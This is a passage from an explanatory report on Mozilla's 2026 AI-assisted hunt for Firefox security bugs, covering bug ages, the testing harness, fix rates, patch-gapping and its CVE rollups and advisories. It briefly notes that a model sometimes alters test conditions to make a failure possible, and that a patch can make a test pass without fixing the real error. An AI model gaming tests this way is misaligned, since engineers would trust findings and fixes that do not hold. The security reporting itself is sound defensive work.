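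A branch missing from a record is harder to interpret. Sometimes the branch never had the bug. According to Mozilla, when a colleague asked for patches for the WebTransport race, the developer who had fixed it replied that ESR 115 did not need one "because that code doesn't exist in that branch". That bug must therefore be newer than ESR 115.

Mistakes in recording which versions are affected can also make a bug look newer than it is. Mozilla at first marked ESR 115 as unaffected by the bug in the object element. A later commenter on the report was "not sure why", and a test on ESR 115 then produced the crash. The surrounding code had changed since 2023, and the faulty loop was in a different function, but the underlying error was the same. If nobody had checked again, this bug would have been in the ESR 140 group and looked up to two years younger than it was.

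A branch can also be missing because Mozilla did not release a fix for it. There is a hint of this in the flaws that had their own CVEs when Mozilla first published the Firefox 150 advisory:

| Severity | Flaws with their own CVE in Firefox 150 | Also listed for ESR 140.10 | Also listed for ESR 115.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Moderate | 18 | 13 | 3 |
| Low | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 38 | 23 | 8 |

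All nine high-severity flaws were in ESR 140, but its advisory listed only one of the eleven low-severity flaws. Some of the low-severity flaws were in new features, which would explain part of the gap, but minor flaws seem unlikely to be so much younger than serious ones. A simpler explanation is that Mozilla often leaves minor flaws unfixed in the support branches, and the advisories for those branches list only the flaws it has fixed in them.

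The list for CVE-2026-6784 also shows signs of older flaws, although it names no support branch and so looks the youngest. Mozilla later removed two bugs from the list and released fixes for them in ESR versions, so at least those two were in an older branch. The list includes nine of the thirteen reports that are older than the scanning system. One of these is bug 1536243. Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 26746*, a later routine report with a higher number, concerns a change for Firefox 86, which came out in February 2021. Someone must therefore have reported bug 1536243 more than five years before Mozilla fixed it.

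These errors mostly make bugs look younger than they are, as when Mozilla wrongly leaves a bug out of an old branch. The share of old bugs among the 271 could therefore be higher than calculated.

### Bugs with a known starting point

Some of the opened reports name the change that introduced the mistake, and those bugs were young.

According to Mozilla's records, the developer who fixed the WebAssembly compiler bug traced it to a change made under bug 1947614. Judging by that number, someone probably opened the request for the change in early 2025. ESR 140 had the compiler bug, so the change must have been in Firefox by June 2025. The bug was therefore probably between ten and fifteen months old when Mozilla released Firefox 150.

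The flaw that made the parent process mistake a number for an object was even newer. Mozilla traced it to Firefox 148 and fixed it in the next release, four weeks later. The scanning system could evidently find new flaws as well as old ones.

Ten of the bugs in the twelve opened reports can be dated at least roughly from branches or bug histories. Six were in ESR 115: those in XSLT, the legend element, HTML tables, the object element, the colour picker and IndexedDB. The WebAssembly, WebTransport and DNS bugs were in ESR 140 but not on the lists for ESR 115, and the mistaken-number bug was in neither. The CVE records contain no dates for the wallpaper and RLBox bugs.

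### Long exposure, but no known attacks

Attackers have had more time to find an old bug. Anyone who discovered one of the bugs in ESR 115 soon after July 2023 could have used it for more than two and a half years, and it would have worked on almost every version of Firefox in that period.

The oldest bugs may also have been more dangerous in the past. Firefox ran web pages in its parent process, with the user's full privileges, until 2016. If an attacker could have exploited the XSLT bug in its first ten years, or the legend bug in about its first five, they would not have needed a separate sandbox escape.

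There is no public evidence that anyone exploited these bugs, and their age is not evidence either way. A bug may go unreported for 20 years because nobody found it, or because attackers found it and had good reason to keep it secret. The mistake in the source code doesn't show whether anyone found it before 2026.

### What the ages suggest about earlier testing

The old bugs are stronger evidence of the limits of Mozilla's earlier testing. At least 109 of the 271 had gone undetected through more than two and a half years of fuzzing, code review and outside research, and many had probably been there much longer. It is less clear that these methods had failed on the youngest bugs, since fuzzing might have found some of them within another year.

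Outside researchers also found old flaws. They reported eight of the nine high-severity flaws that had their own CVEs in Firefox 150, and Mozilla listed four of those eight for ESR 115, about the same proportion as among the 271. Eight flaws are too few for a precise comparison, and some of the researchers may have used AI. But their results seem to differ from the model's mainly in the number of flaws found.

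The figures also do not show that old code is more dangerous than new code. Most of a large program's code is usually old, so many of its bugs are likely to be old too. Mozilla's engineers also chose which files and functions to scan, and they may have favoured older code that they already considered risky. A fair comparison would require knowing how much code of each age the system had searched.

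The ages also matter to Holley's argument that the defects are finite. If most of the 271 were old, Mozilla was largely clearing a backlog, and later scans of the same code should find fewer defects. The records partly support this, since at least 80% of the 271 were in a support branch. But the backlog was still growing. If the records are correct that the 107 bugs in CVE-2026-6786 were absent from ESR 115, developers added them over about two years, or four or five a month, counting only those that Mozilla had found and fixed by April 2026.

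Scanning old files would find such mistakes only after they had reached users. In May, Mozilla said it also planned to have the system scan each new patch as developers added it to Firefox's source code. Mozilla expected this to work at least as well as scanning whole files. A patch scan might have caught the faulty comparison in the WebAssembly compiler about a year earlier, before any release included the mistake.

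## How was a suspected flaw confirmed and fixed?

Mozilla's engineers had been testing language models as security auditors for a few years before 2026. In early attempts, they had models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 examine high-risk code. Mozilla wrote that these audits showed some promise but raised too many false alarms to be practical at scale.

The early models only read the code, which is called static analysis. Reading often isn't enough to tell whether a suspicious line is dangerous. For example, a function that copies a list without checking its length looks like a flaw, but it is harmless if every part of the program that calls it checks the length first. Those checks may be in files that the model hasn't read.

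False alarms take up a lot of time because a person has to investigate each one. Suppose an audit covers 6,000 files, about as many as Opus 4.6 scanned for Anthropic in February, and raises one alarm per file. If one alarm in fifty is correct, the audit finds 120 real flaws and raises 5,880 false alarms. At an hour each, rejecting the false alarms would take one person about three years of full-time work. These numbers are only an illustration, since Mozilla has not published the real rate for its early audits.

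### How the harness tests a suspicion

Mozilla's later system avoids most of this work by having the model itself test suspected flaws. The model works inside a harness, software that gives it tools for tasks such as opening files and running programs, and shows it the results. Mozilla built the harness after fixing the first flaws Anthropic had sent in February. It built on its existing fuzzing infrastructure, which suited the task because fuzzing also involves running Firefox many times and recording what goes wrong.

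A search starts with a target, such as one file of Firefox's source code. The model reads the file and forms a hypothesis, for example that a web page could delete an object while Firefox is still using it. It then writes a test case, often a small web page, to trigger the error. The harness runs the test, and a tool such as AddressSanitizer reports any memory error. If there is none, the model can change the test and try again, or drop the hypothesis.

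Mozilla considers this ability to create and run reproducible tests the key feature of such a harness. "Reproducible" means someone else can run the same test and get the same failure. An engineer who receives a report can therefore start by watching Firefox fail, instead of studying an argument for why it might. After writing a patch, the engineer can run the test again to see whether Firefox still fails.

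If Firefox uses memory it has already released during a test, the error is real, but a failed test doesn't rule the error out, because the model may not have found the right sequence of steps. A harness that drops everything it can't reproduce will therefore drop some real flaws. Mozilla accepted this to get reports its engineers could trust, and it can search the same file again with a better model.

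People still have to judge whether a test is fair, because the model sometimes changes the conditions to make a test possible. For example, it imitated a user choosing a colour and a malicious DNS server. Both situations could really happen, but a model could also make a change that no user or attacker could cause, and the resulting failure in Firefox would look just as convincing.

Running a test is also less conclusive for flaws like the wallpaper bug, which don't produce an error at all.

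### Many searches at once

Mozilla began with small experiments in which Opus 4.6 looked for sandbox escapes. Engineers watched the model work in real time and adjusted its instructions and the harness's logic. Mozilla wrote that even at this stage the model found an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities that required complex reasoning about how Firefox's processes interact.

Once this worked well, Mozilla ran many searches in parallel on temporary virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run as programs on a real one. Each machine searched one target file for bugs and saved its findings to shared storage, where they remained after the machine was gone.

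Mozilla did not explain why it chose temporary machines, but they suit this kind of work. The model's tests are meant to make Firefox malfunction, and a failed test can leave behind damaged files or programs that are still running. Using a new machine for each search keeps one test from affecting the next. It also limits the harm if the model runs something it shouldn't.

The system searched some parts of Firefox more than others. Mozilla used a mixture of human judgement and automated signals, which it has not specified, to choose which files and functions to search. An area with few reported flaws may therefore be safe, or the system may not have searched it much.

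### Replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview

Mozilla had built the system to make changing models easy, and it described the change as "trivial" once everything else was in place. When Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it could use the new model without rebuilding the harness.

According to Mozilla, a more capable model is better at finding possible bugs, writing tests that demonstrate them, and explaining their causes and effects. These gains multiply, so if a new model flags twice as many real bugs as the old one and can write a working test for twice the proportion of them, it will confirm four times as many.

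It is hard to say how much of the increase in April was due to Mythos Preview. Mozilla credited both more capable models and its own improved techniques for using them, and it was improving the system throughout the spring. Separating the two effects would require running Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same code with the same harness and computing time, and Mozilla has not published such a comparison. Opus 4.6 had already searched some of the code, so Mythos Preview may have had fewer easy bugs left to find.

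### From a finding to a bug report

Before a confirmed test failure becomes a bug report that an engineer can act on, Mozilla has to remove duplicates. These can be hard to recognize because two virtual machines that start from different files might reach the same faulty function, and their tests might fail in different ways.

Staff then triage the bug, deciding how serious it is and who should fix it. Mozilla wrote that finding bugs was "necessary but not sufficient", and that the scanning had to be part of the process it uses for all its security bugs. It expects that other projects could reuse a harness, but not the rest of the system, because that depends on each project's code, tools and procedures. Mozilla revised its own version many times, with constant feedback from the engineers receiving the bugs.

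A reproducible test also helps staff work out which versions of Firefox have the bug. Mozilla corrected its mistake about the object element bug in ESR 115 only after someone ran the test on that branch. Without a test that anyone could run, Mozilla might have left ESR 115 users without a fix.

### Who wrote the patches?

Some press coverage credited AI with fixing the flaws as well as finding them. Velasco, in *Firefox Maker Mozilla Says AI Could End the Era of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, wrote that AI had written many of the fixes in Firefox 150, but gave no source. The idea may have come from Mozilla's April announcement, which described using AI models "to find and fix latent security vulnerabilities" without specifying who wrote the patches.

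Mozilla's more detailed account in May makes Velasco's claim look doubtful. Mozilla wrote that more than 100 people had contributed code to the effort. It said people wrote and reviewed patches, while others built the scanning system, triaged bugs, tested the fixes and managed their release. It did not mention any patches written by a model.

Claude can write patches, and Anthropic had sent one with its first report to Mozilla. Even a patch that Mozilla doesn't use can help an engineer, because it suggests where the mistake is. But a patch can stop a test from failing without correcting the underlying error, so someone who knows the code has to check for this. For example, if a page can delete an object at five different moments and the test uses only one of them, preventing deletion at that moment will make the test pass but leave the other four unfixed.

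There may also be several reasonable places to fix a bug. For the bug in which the parent process wrongly treated a number as an object, the report included suggested fixes at three levels, from the exact point of failure to the whole JavaScript engine. A broader change protects against similar mistakes but is more likely to break something else. This bug illustrates Mozilla's statement that "every bug requires care and attention to properly fix".

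Mozilla may since have given the models a larger role in fixing bugs. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) credits the scanning system with having "helped remediate" hundreds of vulnerabilities, and in November Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote that Mozilla uses language models "to identify and fix" security bugs. Neither phrase shows how much of the code in the fixes comes from a model. Sylvestre Ledru, a director of engineering at Mozilla, gave a talk on the subject in the summer. According to its summary, Pass the SALT's *Firefox & security LLM* (2026), language models can speed up some security work, but Mozilla has to review their output and fit it carefully into its existing practices.

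### The number of fixes each month

Finding bugs had become much faster, but fixing them still depended on how many engineers were available. This was already a problem with Anthropic's first batch of reports, which Brian Grinstead called "a large influx" in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Several engineering teams helped check the reports and write patches, and Grinstead compared the effort to an incident response, the emergency work that usually follows an attack. That batch had just over 100 bugs, most with no security impact. In April, Mozilla released fixes for four times as many bugs, all of them security bugs.

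| Period | Security bugs fixed per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | About 20 to 30 |
| February and March 2026 | About 60 to 70 |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| May to October 2026 | Very roughly 120 to 220 (estimate) |

The figures up to April come from Mozilla. April's total was 14 to 21 times the usual monthly number in 2025. Mozilla counts a fix in the month it reaches users, so engineers probably wrote some of the April patches in March. The comparison with 2025 seems fair in another respect, because the 2025 figures should also include memory errors that nobody had proved exploitable.

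The estimate for May to October is based on a later statement by Holley, reported in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), that Mozilla had released more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same part of 2025. If Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 bugs a month from February to October 2025, seven times that total is about 1,260 to 1,890. Subtracting roughly 550 for February, March and April leaves about 700 to 1,340 for May to October. The true number could be higher, since Holley said "more than" seven times.

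Mozilla probably fixed fewer bugs in a typical month after April, but still several times as many as in 2025. In *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, Arghire (2026) counted 167 security patches in Firefox 159 alone, which came out in October. If Mozilla was working through a limited backlog, the monthly totals should fall. But it was also adding new code and gaining access to stronger models, so the totals don't reveal how much of the backlog was left.

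Mozilla has not published the cost of the scanning, the number of findings it rejected, or the average time needed for a fix. The cost would help smaller projects, which Mozilla has encouraged to start scanning their own code, decide whether they can pay for the computing time. Many of them have only a few volunteers, so they would also need to know whether they could keep up with the repairs. The number of rejected findings would show how well the harness removes false alarms. Mozilla's engineers clearly think it does so well enough, but without that number outsiders can't compare it with other systems.

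Mozilla probably found and fixed at least one bug, the mistaken number, within about four weeks. It built its scanning system after dealing with Anthropic's February reports and released the fix for this bug on 24 March. Some other fixes may have taken much longer, especially those that affected several parts of the browser.

### Hiding the tests until the release

Each confirmed bug leaves Mozilla with a test for it. Developers normally add such tests, called regression tests, to a program's permanent collection and run them after every change to check that old bugs haven't come back. But anyone can read the tests in an open-source project, and a test for a security bug shows an attacker how to trigger the bug.

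An attacker can use this information against people who haven't installed the update yet. This is called patch-gapping, and it used to require an expert who could work quickly. According to Antipov, Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3, a Chinese AI model, can use some patches for bugs that stronger models found. Mozilla has therefore gone back to keeping regression tests private until it releases the fix, and now updates Firefox every week.

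Mozilla also plans to change the order in which it releases fixes. It would release fixes for content-process flaws and sandbox escapes at different times, so its patches should reveal only half of an attack at a time. Holley said this would require coordinating several development processes, and Mozilla has not announced when it will start.

### Scanning patches as they arrive

In May, Mozilla planned to scan patches as part of its continuous integration system, which automatically builds and tests Firefox whenever a developer changes the code. Mozilla was optimistic about the scanning because models can handle many forms of context.

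A patch is convenient to check. It is usually much shorter than a file and shows the model exactly what changed. The developer still remembers the reasons for the change and can correct a mistake before it reaches users, so Mozilla doesn't have to prepare a security update or worry about patch-gapping.

A harmless-looking patch can break an assumption elsewhere in the code. For example, a developer might make a function run a page's scripts earlier than before and cause a use-after-free in a file the patch doesn't touch. The model would have to look well beyond the changed lines to find it. False alarms would also be more disruptive than in a scan of old code, because they would interrupt developers while they work.

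By late October, Mozilla was checking code changes for new defects, according to Antipov, who did not specify the method. These checks may be the patch scanning that Mozilla planned in May, but they could also include ordinary tests and human review. Mozilla has not published any results from them.

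## Which releases and advisories carried the fixes?

On 21 April 2026 Mozilla released five updates with fixes for flaws Mythos Preview had found. Firefox 150 was the main one. Two were for the Extended Support Release (ESR) branches, and two were for Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program, which shares much of Firefox's code. Each update had its own advisory.

Mozilla counts the 271 in Firefox 150, but it also fixed other flaws that the model had found in Firefox 149.0.2, 150.0.1 and 150.0.2. Those smaller updates had counterparts on the other branches too:

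| Date (2026) | Release | Advisory | Rollups (CVE-2026-) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Firefox 149.0.2 | MFSA 2026-25 | 5731, 5734, 5735 |
| 7 April | Firefox ESR 115.34.1 | MFSA 2026-26 | 5731 |
| 21 April | Firefox 150 | MFSA 2026-30 | 6784, 6785, 6786 |
| 21 April | Firefox ESR 115.35 | MFSA 2026-31 | 6785 |
| 21 April | Firefox ESR 140.10 | MFSA 2026-32 | 6785, 6786 |
| 21 April | Thunderbird 150 | MFSA 2026-33 | 6784, 6785, 6786 |
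| 21 April | Thunderbird 140.10 | MFSA 2026-34 | 6785, 6786 |
| 28 April | Firefox 150.0.1 | MFSA 2026-35 | 7322, 7323, 7324 |
| 28 April | Firefox ESR 140.10.1 | MFSA 2026-36 | 7322, 7323 |
| 28 April | Firefox ESR 115.35.1 | MFSA 2026-37 | 7322 |
| 30 April | Thunderbird 150.0.1 | MFSA 2026-38 | 7322, 7323, 7324 |
| 30 April | Thunderbird 140.10.1 | MFSA 2026-39 | 7322, 7323 |
| 7 May | Firefox 150.0.2 | MFSA 2026-40 | 8092, 8093 |
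| 7 May | Firefox ESR 115.35.2 | MFSA 2026-42 | 8092 |
| 8 May | Thunderbird 140.10.2 | MFSA 2026-44 | 8092 |

According to the rollups' titles, some of these fixes also went into Firefox ESR 140.9.1 and 140.10.2, and into Thunderbird 140.9.1, 149.0.2 and 150.0.2.

### How fixes reach the older branches

Developers usually fix a flaw in the newest code first. Copying the fix into an older branch is called backporting. This is easy if the faulty lines are the same in both versions, but the surrounding code has often changed. In ESR 115, for instance, the faulty loop behind the object element bug was in a different function, so developers could not apply the newer patch in the same place. An adapted patch also needs its own testing because it may interact differently with the older code.

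Mozilla sorted the Firefox 150 rollups by the branches that got the fixes. The fixes in CVE-2026-6785 went to every branch, those in CVE-2026-6786 went to every branch except ESR 115, and those in CVE-2026-6784 went only to Firefox 150 and Thunderbird 150. ESR 115 got the fixes from only one of the three rollups, but many of the flaws in the other two were probably in code that ESR 115 never had.

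ESR 140.10 and ESR 115.35 both accompanied Firefox 150. Their version numbers reflect this, since the two parts of each add up to 150.

Some fixes reach an old branch much later than they reach the main release. Mozilla's advisory for ESR 115.35 includes CVE-2026-2781, an integer overflow in NSS, the library Firefox uses for cryptography. The advisories for Firefox 150 and ESR 140.10 don't list the flaw, and its CVE number is close to those in February's advisory for Firefox 148, so Mozilla had probably fixed it in the newer versions about two months earlier.

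### The Thunderbird updates

The advisory for Thunderbird 150 lists the same flaws as the one for Firefox 150, except for one in Firefox for Android. The flaws posed less risk to Thunderbird users. Mozilla (2026) explained that attackers generally can't exploit them through email, because Thunderbird doesn't run scripts when someone reads a message. They could still be dangerous where Thunderbird works like a browser.

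The qualification "generally" matters because an email can contain tables and images, and a flaw in the code that displays them might be exploitable without a script. Mozilla has not said whether any of the 271 were flaws of this kind.

Thunderbird's smaller updates came out later than Firefox's. Thunderbird 150.0.1 came out two days after Firefox 150.0.1 (Mozilla, 2026), and Thunderbird 140.10.2 came out one day after the corresponding Firefox updates (Mozilla, 2026). In the meantime, an attacker could compare the old and new Firefox code to look for flaws that Thunderbird still had.

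### How to read a rollup entry

CVE-2026-6785, the largest of the three Firefox 150 rollups, is a typical example:

| Part of the entry | What it contains | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Firefox 150, ESR 140.10 and ESR 115.35; Thunderbird 150 and 140.10 | The first version on each branch that has the fixes |
| Reporter | Six named people and the Mozilla Fuzzing Team | Credit for the whole group, without matching people to bugs |
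| Impact | High | One rating for the whole group |
| Description | Firefox 149, ESR 140.9 and ESR 115.34; Thunderbird 149 and 140.9 | The last version on each branch that lacks the fixes |
| References | A link to a list of bug numbers | The only part that separates one bug from another |

The description names Firefox 149 as a version that had the bugs, but many of them were also in earlier versions. Someone still using Firefox 147 in April could not assume it was safe.

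Mozilla's standard sentence about memory corruption follows the list of versions and gives no information specific to this group. Mozilla used the same sentence for CVE-2026-7322, which it rated critical. Mozilla (2026) used it again in May for CVE-2026-8974, a rollup in ESR 140.11 that it rated moderate.

CVE-2026-6784 has the fewest bugs of the three rollups but credits thirteen people, compared with six for CVE-2026-6785 and eight for CVE-2026-6786. Four people are credited in all three: Brian Grinstead, Christian Holler, Maurice Dauer and Tom Schuster. CVE-2026-6784 may credit more people because it has more of the 45 bugs that Mythos Preview did not find, which various engineers could have reported during their ordinary work. It also has nine of the thirteen reports that are older than the scanning system, which supports this explanation.

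Like the other rollups, the entry does not mention Claude Mythos Preview or AI, because Mozilla credits people and teams. Even an outside researcher's credit may not show whether AI was involved. In August, for example, Mozilla (2026) credited a use-after-free in WebAssembly to "Amy Burnett of OpenAI" without saying whether she had used a model.

### Two bugs that got their own entries

Mozilla moved two bugs out of the rollup CVE-2026-6784 and gave them their own entries in the Firefox 150 advisory, CVE-2026-7321 and CVE-2026-8091. The bug numbers in NVD's copy of CVE-2026-7321 and in MITRE's *CVE-2026-8091* (2026) match the two removed from the rollup, so the edits added no new fixes.

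Their histories are a little confusing because Mozilla published the new entries in stages:

- On 21 April, Firefox 150 and Thunderbird 150 fixed both bugs as part of CVE-2026-6784.
- On 28 April, ESR 140.10.1 fixed both bugs on that branch. Mozilla published CVE-2026-7321, but at first the entry named only the ESR version.
- On 29 April, Mozilla added Firefox 150 and Thunderbird 150 to that entry. It added Thunderbird 140.10.1 the next day.
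- On 7 May, ESR 115.35.2 fixed the audio and video bug on the oldest branch, and Mozilla published CVE-2026-8091.

Mozilla also had to correct the second entry. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-8091* (2026) shows that Mozilla originally listed the fixed versions as ESR 140.10.2 and ESR 115.35.2. Later that day, Mozilla changed ESR 140.10.2 to ESR 140.10.1 and added Firefox 150. ESR 140 users could therefore have had the fix for nine days before anyone outside Mozilla could look it up by its own CVE number.

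ESR 115 users did not get the fix for CVE-2026-8091, which Mozilla (2026) rated high severity, until sixteen days after Firefox 150. Attackers could have studied the repaired code throughout that time, but the fix was one of hundreds of changes and had no separate description until 7 May, which probably made the flaw harder to pick out.

The original grouping was also misleading for administrators whose organisations used an ESR. CVE-2026-6784 appeared to cover only bugs in the main release, so they had no reason to think they were affected. Red Hat, which distributes an ESR with its version of Linux, now marks the Firefox packages in four major versions of its system as affected by CVE-2026-8091.

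Once the audio and video bug had its own entry, CISA scored it 9.8 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for the rollup it had come from. CISA assumed that the attack was easy and that the victim didn't have to do anything. Red Hat assumed the opposite on both points and scored the bug 7.5. Red Hat's assumption about the victim seems more realistic for a browser, since a person normally has to open a malicious page to be attacked.

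### Why did Mozilla rate CVE-2026-7322 critical?

CVE-2026-7322 is a rollup of 19 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.0.1, so none of them is among the 271. Mozilla rated it critical, one level above the Firefox 150 rollups, and gave no reason.

Mozilla (2026) gave the same rating in the advisory for ESR 115.35.1, and Mozilla (2026) repeated it for Thunderbird 140.10.1, so it doesn't look like a mistake on a single page. However, the rating in all the advisories may have come from one internal record, and any mistake there would appear in all of them.

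The Firefox 150.0.1 advisory has an overall impact label of "high", which seems to contradict the critical entry it contains. These overall labels are not reliable. Mozilla (2026) labelled the ESR 115.34.1 advisory "low", even though its only entry was a rollup rated high.

A rollup probably takes the rating of its most serious bug, which would explain why the Firefox 150 rollups were all rated high despite containing many lesser flaws. If so, one critical bug among the 19 would have been enough to make CVE-2026-7322 critical.

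It is less clear why Mozilla rated CVE-2026-7322 critical. Under Mozilla's current definition, the bug might have been disclosed, used in attacks, or exceptionally easy to exploit. The two flaws that Mozilla rated critical in Firefox 152.0.6 in July had public exploit code, but Mozilla reported nothing similar about CVE-2026-7322.

In GCVE's copy of the record, CISA lists exploitation as "none" on 30 April, two days after the release, which is some evidence against a known attack. CISA also marks the flaw as "automatable", meaning that an attacker could automate the steps of an attack. It did not do this for CVE-2026-6784 or CVE-2026-6786, so perhaps one of the 19 bugs was unusually easy to exploit. But it also marked CVE-2026-8091 as automatable, and Mozilla rated that flaw only high. Alternatively, an engineer may have applied an older meaning of "critical", since Mozilla has acknowledged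 that its staff used the rating inconsistently.

The bugs seem to come from the same period of scanning as those in Firefox 150. FreeBSD's list for CVE-2026-7322 has 16 bug numbers in the range that covers most of the earlier rollups. One of them, 2028886, comes immediately before two bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla probably had some patches ready for 21 April and needed another week for the rest.

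### The end of the rollups

Mozilla (2026) still used rollups in its July advisory for ESR 140.13. By 2 November it had stopped grouping the memory safety bugs it found internally and was publishing each one separately. Braun and Kerschbaumer explained that Mozilla made the change because it anticipated a possible revision to the CVE Numbering Rules, which govern how organisations assign CVEs.

The new format should make the entries more useful, because each memory safety bug can have its own public component, severity rating and description from the start. The WebRTC bug had none of these while it was part of a rollup. When Mozilla gave it a separate entry, readers could see that it was a moderate-severity sandbox escape in the networking code.

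But CVE totals from before and after the change can't be compared directly. Firefox 159, released in late October, had 167 security patches by Arghire's count. The Firefox 150 advisory listed 41 CVEs when Mozilla first published it. Someone comparing these numbers would think Mozilla had fixed about four times as many flaws in the later release.

The 41 CVEs covered 354 bugs. In the new format, the April advisory would have had about 354 entries, more than twice as many as Firefox 159. The number of bugs therefore fell by about half, although the advisories appear to show a fourfold increase.

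The same problem affects annual totals. The three Firefox 150 rollups count as three vulnerabilities in a CVE database, but the same bugs would have counted as 316 under the new format. A chart of Firefox's CVEs for 2026 could therefore show a large jump in the second half of the year even if Mozilla fixed bugs at a steady rate.

### Faster releases

Even the comparison between 354 and 167 isn't quite fair, because Mozilla had less time to collect fixes for Firefox 159. In the spring it released a new numbered version every four weeks, but in September it switched to a faster cycle. ESR 140.14, the counterpart of Firefox 154, came out on 18 August. ESR 115.40, the counterpart of Firefox 155, came out two weeks later (Mozilla, 2026).

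Firefox reached version 159 about eight weeks later, again at a rate of one version every two weeks. The weekly updates Antipov describes probably include the smaller ones in between.

Dividing the number of fixes by the length of each release cycle gives about 88 a week for Firefox 150 and 84 for Firefox 159, nearly the same rate. The comparison is rough because it ignores fixes in smaller updates and covers only two releases. Depending on the method, the number of fixes can seem to have risen fourfold, fallen by half or hardly changed between the same two releases.

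A shorter cycle leaves attackers less time for patch-gapping, because users get each fix sooner after it enters the public source code. It also means more work for organisations that test every version before installing it. An organisation that takes three weeks to approve an update would now always be at least one version behind.

### What users and administrators had to do

Users needed to install the update for their branch, because Mozilla's advisories listed no workarounds. Firefox normally downloads updates automatically, so most people only had to restart the browser.

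| Product and branch | First version with the fixes of 21 April | Version after the early May updates |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 150 | 150.0.2 |
| Firefox ESR 140 | 140.10 | 140.10.2 |
| Firefox ESR 115 | 115.35 | 115.35.2 |
| Thunderbird | 150 | 150.0.2 |
| Thunderbird 140 | 140.10 | 140.10.2 |

Administrators had to check which branch each computer used before comparing version numbers, because ESR 115.35 had fixes that Firefox 149 lacked. The CVE records therefore list a separate range of safe versions for each branch.

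Other organisations passed on Mozilla's advice. On 30 April, for example, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) encouraged users and administrators to install the Thunderbird updates released that day.

These secondary sources are sometimes wrong. FreeBSD's entry for CVE-2026-7322 lists ESR versions below 140.10.0 as affected, which implies that 140.10.0 was safe. Mozilla's advisory lists the bugs as present in 140.10.0 and fixed in 140.10.1. A FreeBSD administrator who relied on the entry could have left a critical flaw in place.

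The title of the CVE record for the same rollup is also misleading because it now mentions only Thunderbird, although the description lists the fixed Firefox versions. An administrator who searched the titles for Firefox would have missed the record, so checking Mozilla's advisory for each product was safer.

All the versions in the table are out of date as of December 2026. Anyone still using one is missing months of later fixes and should install the newest version available for their system.
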